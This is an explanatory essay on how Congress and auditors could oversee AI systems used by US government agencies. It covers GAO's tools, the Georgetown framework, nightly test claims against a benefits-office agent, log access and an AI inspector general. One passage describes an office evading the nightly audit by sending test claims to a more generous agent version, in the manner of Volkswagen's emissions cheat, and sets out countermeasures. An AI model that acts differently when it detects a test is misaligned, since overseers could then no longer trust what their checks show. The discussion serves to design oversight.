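GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026) lists more specialised tools, including one, already in operation, that searches the audits of organisations receiving federal money, and another that groups large volumes of text, such as public comments, by theme. It gives "potential benefits" for them but no measured ones. In its *AI Strategy* (2026), GAO rates itself below the top level of a three-level scale in all five areas it assessed. It still has to develop measures of success and a way to track costs and benefits. A person must review any AI-generated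 material that informs an audit, and GAO must disclose it.

In its strategic plan for 2027–2032, released in October 2026, GAO says it wants to assess how the government uses and oversees AI, and to hire specialists in AI and data science more quickly. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) also reports that departures have badly affected GAO's own IT unit. Because GAO's total staff is falling, new specialists will probably replace other auditors instead of adding to their number.

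Tools for legislators themselves are at an even earlier stage. GAO uses a working group on AI to share its experience with other bodies that serve Congress, and Brown thinks some of GAO's tools might suit those bodies. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could help members of Congress negotiate and draft a law quickly when the executive abuses AI, or resolve constituents' problems sooner. Even if AI sped up drafting, the president could still veto the bill.

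Overseers also depend on what agencies write down. GAO found that the IRS's AI inventory was incomplete and that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled people to support or develop AI tools. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that the tax inspector general found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks data quality checks on its high-impact models. Even an auditor with excellent software would have to work from those records, which is one reason to require agencies to build oversight into the systems themselves.

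### The Georgetown framework

Cohen and colleagues want agencies, not claimants, to be responsible for finding mistakes. They think courts and individual appeals are poorly suited to automated decisions, because a fault may become visible only when thousands of cases are examined together.

Under their framework, an agency would publish monthly approval rates for each demographic group and pool most appeals so that patterns were easier to see. Human experts would decide a share of real cases again without seeing the AI system's recommendation. If any of these measures revealed a systematic fault, the agency would have to reprocess every affected case and reverse wrongful refusals without waiting for anyone to appeal. The agency's leaders and the system's designers would have to go through the agency's application process themselves. A new information commission would publish much of the information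 that people now have to request.

The blind reviews are the most promising part, because reviewers cannot defer to a recommendation they have not seen. If the invented benefits office reviewed 1 per cent of its 200,000 yearly claims this way, at two hours each, it would need just over two full-time reviewers. The monthly figures would be harder to interpret. Approval rates might fall because the agent had become harsher or because more people with weak claims had applied. Many agencies also do not record details such as race.

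Cohen and colleagues also want automated systems to favour the claimant, so that agencies do not refuse too many people and then rely on correcting the mistakes later. That could protect sick people, but it changes who gets the allowance. Legislators who wanted doubtful claims refused could fairly call it drift. The paper largely sets aside the cost of its proposals and makes no recommendations on law enforcement or border control, so it would not settle how to oversee ICE's tools.

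### A benefits office tested every night

Suppose a law gives an outside auditor an account in the benefits office's system. Every night she submits 200 pairs of made-up claims, all of which should succeed. The claims in each pair differ only in whether the medical letter comes from a large hospital or a small clinic. The agent handles them like real claims, but the office doesn't pay them.

On a normal night the agent wrongly refuses about 2 per cent, or four claims of each kind. The update from the earlier example then makes it give less weight to letters from small clinics, and it refuses 900 qualifying people over three months. If 6,000 qualifying people apply with such letters in that time, the update adds 15 percentage points to their refusal rate. The morning after the update, the auditor sees about 34 refusals among the small-clinic claims and still four among the others. She knows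 which night the change happened, which points to the update, and about ten people have been harmed so far.

An auditor who drew 299 files at random at the end of the year would find one or two of the 900 on average, and would have a 26 per cent chance of finding none. Even if she found two, she would have little reason to suspect the clinics.

The nightly auditor has to choose what to test. Checking 20 features in this way would take 8,000 runs a night, while the office receives about 550 real claims a day. If she tested one feature a night, the fault might go unnoticed for 20 days and harm 200 people. She could run the full set whenever the supplier announced a new version and rotate the features on other nights. She would also need a strict standard of proof. If she investigated every difference that had a one in 20 chance of arising by luck, she would get an average of one false lead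 each night she ran the full set. With a threshold of one in 10,000, she would get less than one a year and still catch the small-clinic fault.

Much would stay hidden from her. The tests cannot show that staff lose letters before the agent reads them, or that someone on the telephone tells callers not to bother applying. Made-up claims are tidier than real ones, so she would miss a fault that affected only blurred scans or rare illnesses unless she thought to include them. If the office adopted a stricter reading of "too ill to work", she would see refusals jump overnight, but she would not see who ordered the change or whether it was lawful. She would have a better chance of finding some of these problems through a yearly sample of real files, with interviews.

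The office could also cheat by sending the auditor's claims to a more generous version of its agent, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less when their software detected an emissions test. The auditor could make this harder by disguising copies of old claims as new ones, changing her tests often so that staff could not learn them, and checking whether real claimants fared as well as her invented ones.

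### Access to logs and old models

GAO has to ask agencies for their records, and some never answered its questions about DOGE. With standing access, auditors could read the logs without asking. Congress would probably have to require such access by law, over the objections of agencies and perhaps the president. An agency could still cut off access, but GAO would know the same day instead of after months of unanswered requests.

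An account that can read many agencies' logs would attract hackers, and its holders could misuse it. Cohen and colleagues would therefore make the access read-only, keep the overseers away from citizens' personal data and make it a crime for them to remove data deliberately. Permanent logs would record everything the overseers did, and a committee of Congress would receive regular reports. However, the privacy rule would keep the overseers from seeing some errors. In the benefits office, an auditor who may not open a medical letter can see that the agent refused the claim, but not that it misread the letter.

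Replaying a decision also requires the model version that made it. A contract could oblige the supplier to keep every version for as long as claimants can appeal, or to leave a copy with a third party. Suppliers might refuse to leave a copy outside the company because it would be easier to steal, and they might charge heavily for keeping old versions ready to run. If the supplier runs the replay, the auditor has to trust the company she is checking to use the right version, a problem that a third party's copy would avoid.

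Trade secrecy could still keep the results from the public. Cohen and colleagues would narrow the exemption that lets agencies withhold suppliers' trade secrets from people who request records. They would also end the legal preference for private suppliers, so that agencies could build more of their own systems.

### Automatic reports and subpoenas

O'Keefe and colleagues raise as open research questions whether government AI could send chosen committees updates in real time, or report wrongdoing to Congress without an official's help. In the benefits office, the system might alert a committee whenever someone changed a threshold or the refusal rate rose by two percentage points in a week.

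If each of the 445 high-impact uses in the federal inventory produced one such alert a week, Congress would receive more than 23,000 a year. GAO could sort them, but an agency could avoid triggering many of them by splitting a large change into several small ones. A committee run by the president's party could also leave the alerts unread, so a law should require that minority members receive them too.

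A system that complied with subpoenas automatically would be more powerful. It would check that a committee's demand was genuine, search the agency's logs and messages, and send what it found. Dutch officials would have struggled to keep Palmen's memo from such a system. But the records might also contain medical details, the names of informants or advice that a president could lawfully keep private, and a court could not keep these secret once the committee had read them. A president would be unlikely to sign a law requiring such a system. Congress might have more success with software that locked the relevant records as soon as a subpoena arrived and gave the committee a list of them. Officials could still delay handing over the records, but they could not secretly delete any on the list.

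For secret programmes, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a more modest possibility, in which one AI system audits another without revealing sensitive information. The auditing system might read classified logs inside an agency and report to a committee only whether they showed that a particular rule had been broken. Members would have to trust the system and whoever set it up, so they would gain very little if the agency or its supplier had set it up.

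### Approval before use

Congress could also require agencies to get its approval before using AI systems for certain purposes. Since the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been unable to overrule an executive decision by a vote of one chamber, so it would probably have to ban a use and then pass a law for each exception. Approving all 445 high-impact uses in one year would take nearly two laws every working day. Members would end up voting on bundles of uses that agencies had put together, and agencies would have another reason to deny that a system was high-impact.

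If Congress approved a particular model, the approval could also be out of date within weeks, when the supplier updated the model. Congress would do better to choose a few functions, such as refusing benefits, and for each one approve the system's purpose, the tests it must pass and its maximum error rate. Someone other than the agency and the supplier would still need to run those tests. In a parliamentary system, the government would win the vote more easily, perhaps too easily, because its own majority would be judging its software.

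### An inspector general for AI

Cohen and colleagues propose an Office of Government Integrity, a new independent agency that would work with the inspectors general. It would look for systems that agencies had configured to hide unlawful conduct, frustrate oversight or concentrate too much power in one part of the executive. It could compel documents and testimony, and probe agencies' systems for weaknesses as an attacker would. It would report to the White House and Congress, and would have to alert the public immediately to the worst abuses, such as an agency secretly passing government data to a private company.

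The office could not block anything. Cohen and colleagues chose this limit because an overseer with too much power can obstruct work that the public needs. Yet they argue that disclosure often fails to bring change and that proper oversight requires set consequences for abuse. Their office would mostly disclose information, so Congress or the courts would have to impose any consequences. But Cohen and colleagues propose the office partly because they consider Congress and the courts weak checks.

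The office's independence is also less secure than it looked when the paper appeared in May 2026, because *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided the next month, might allow the president to dismiss its head at will. Cohen and colleagues note that the administration had already dismissed most agencies' inspectors general. Some VA employees allege that Trump's choice of inspector general there is weakening oversight (Newhouse, 2026, *Trump's IG pick at the VA is 'watering down' oversight*).

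Congress could instead put the office in the legislative branch, beside GAO. Cohen and colleagues considered this but doubted that Congress would be forceful enough, and the DOGE audit partly supports this doubt. But GAO could at least name the agencies that ignored its requests, whereas a president who can dismiss the head of an oversight office may be able to stop the office from making requests.
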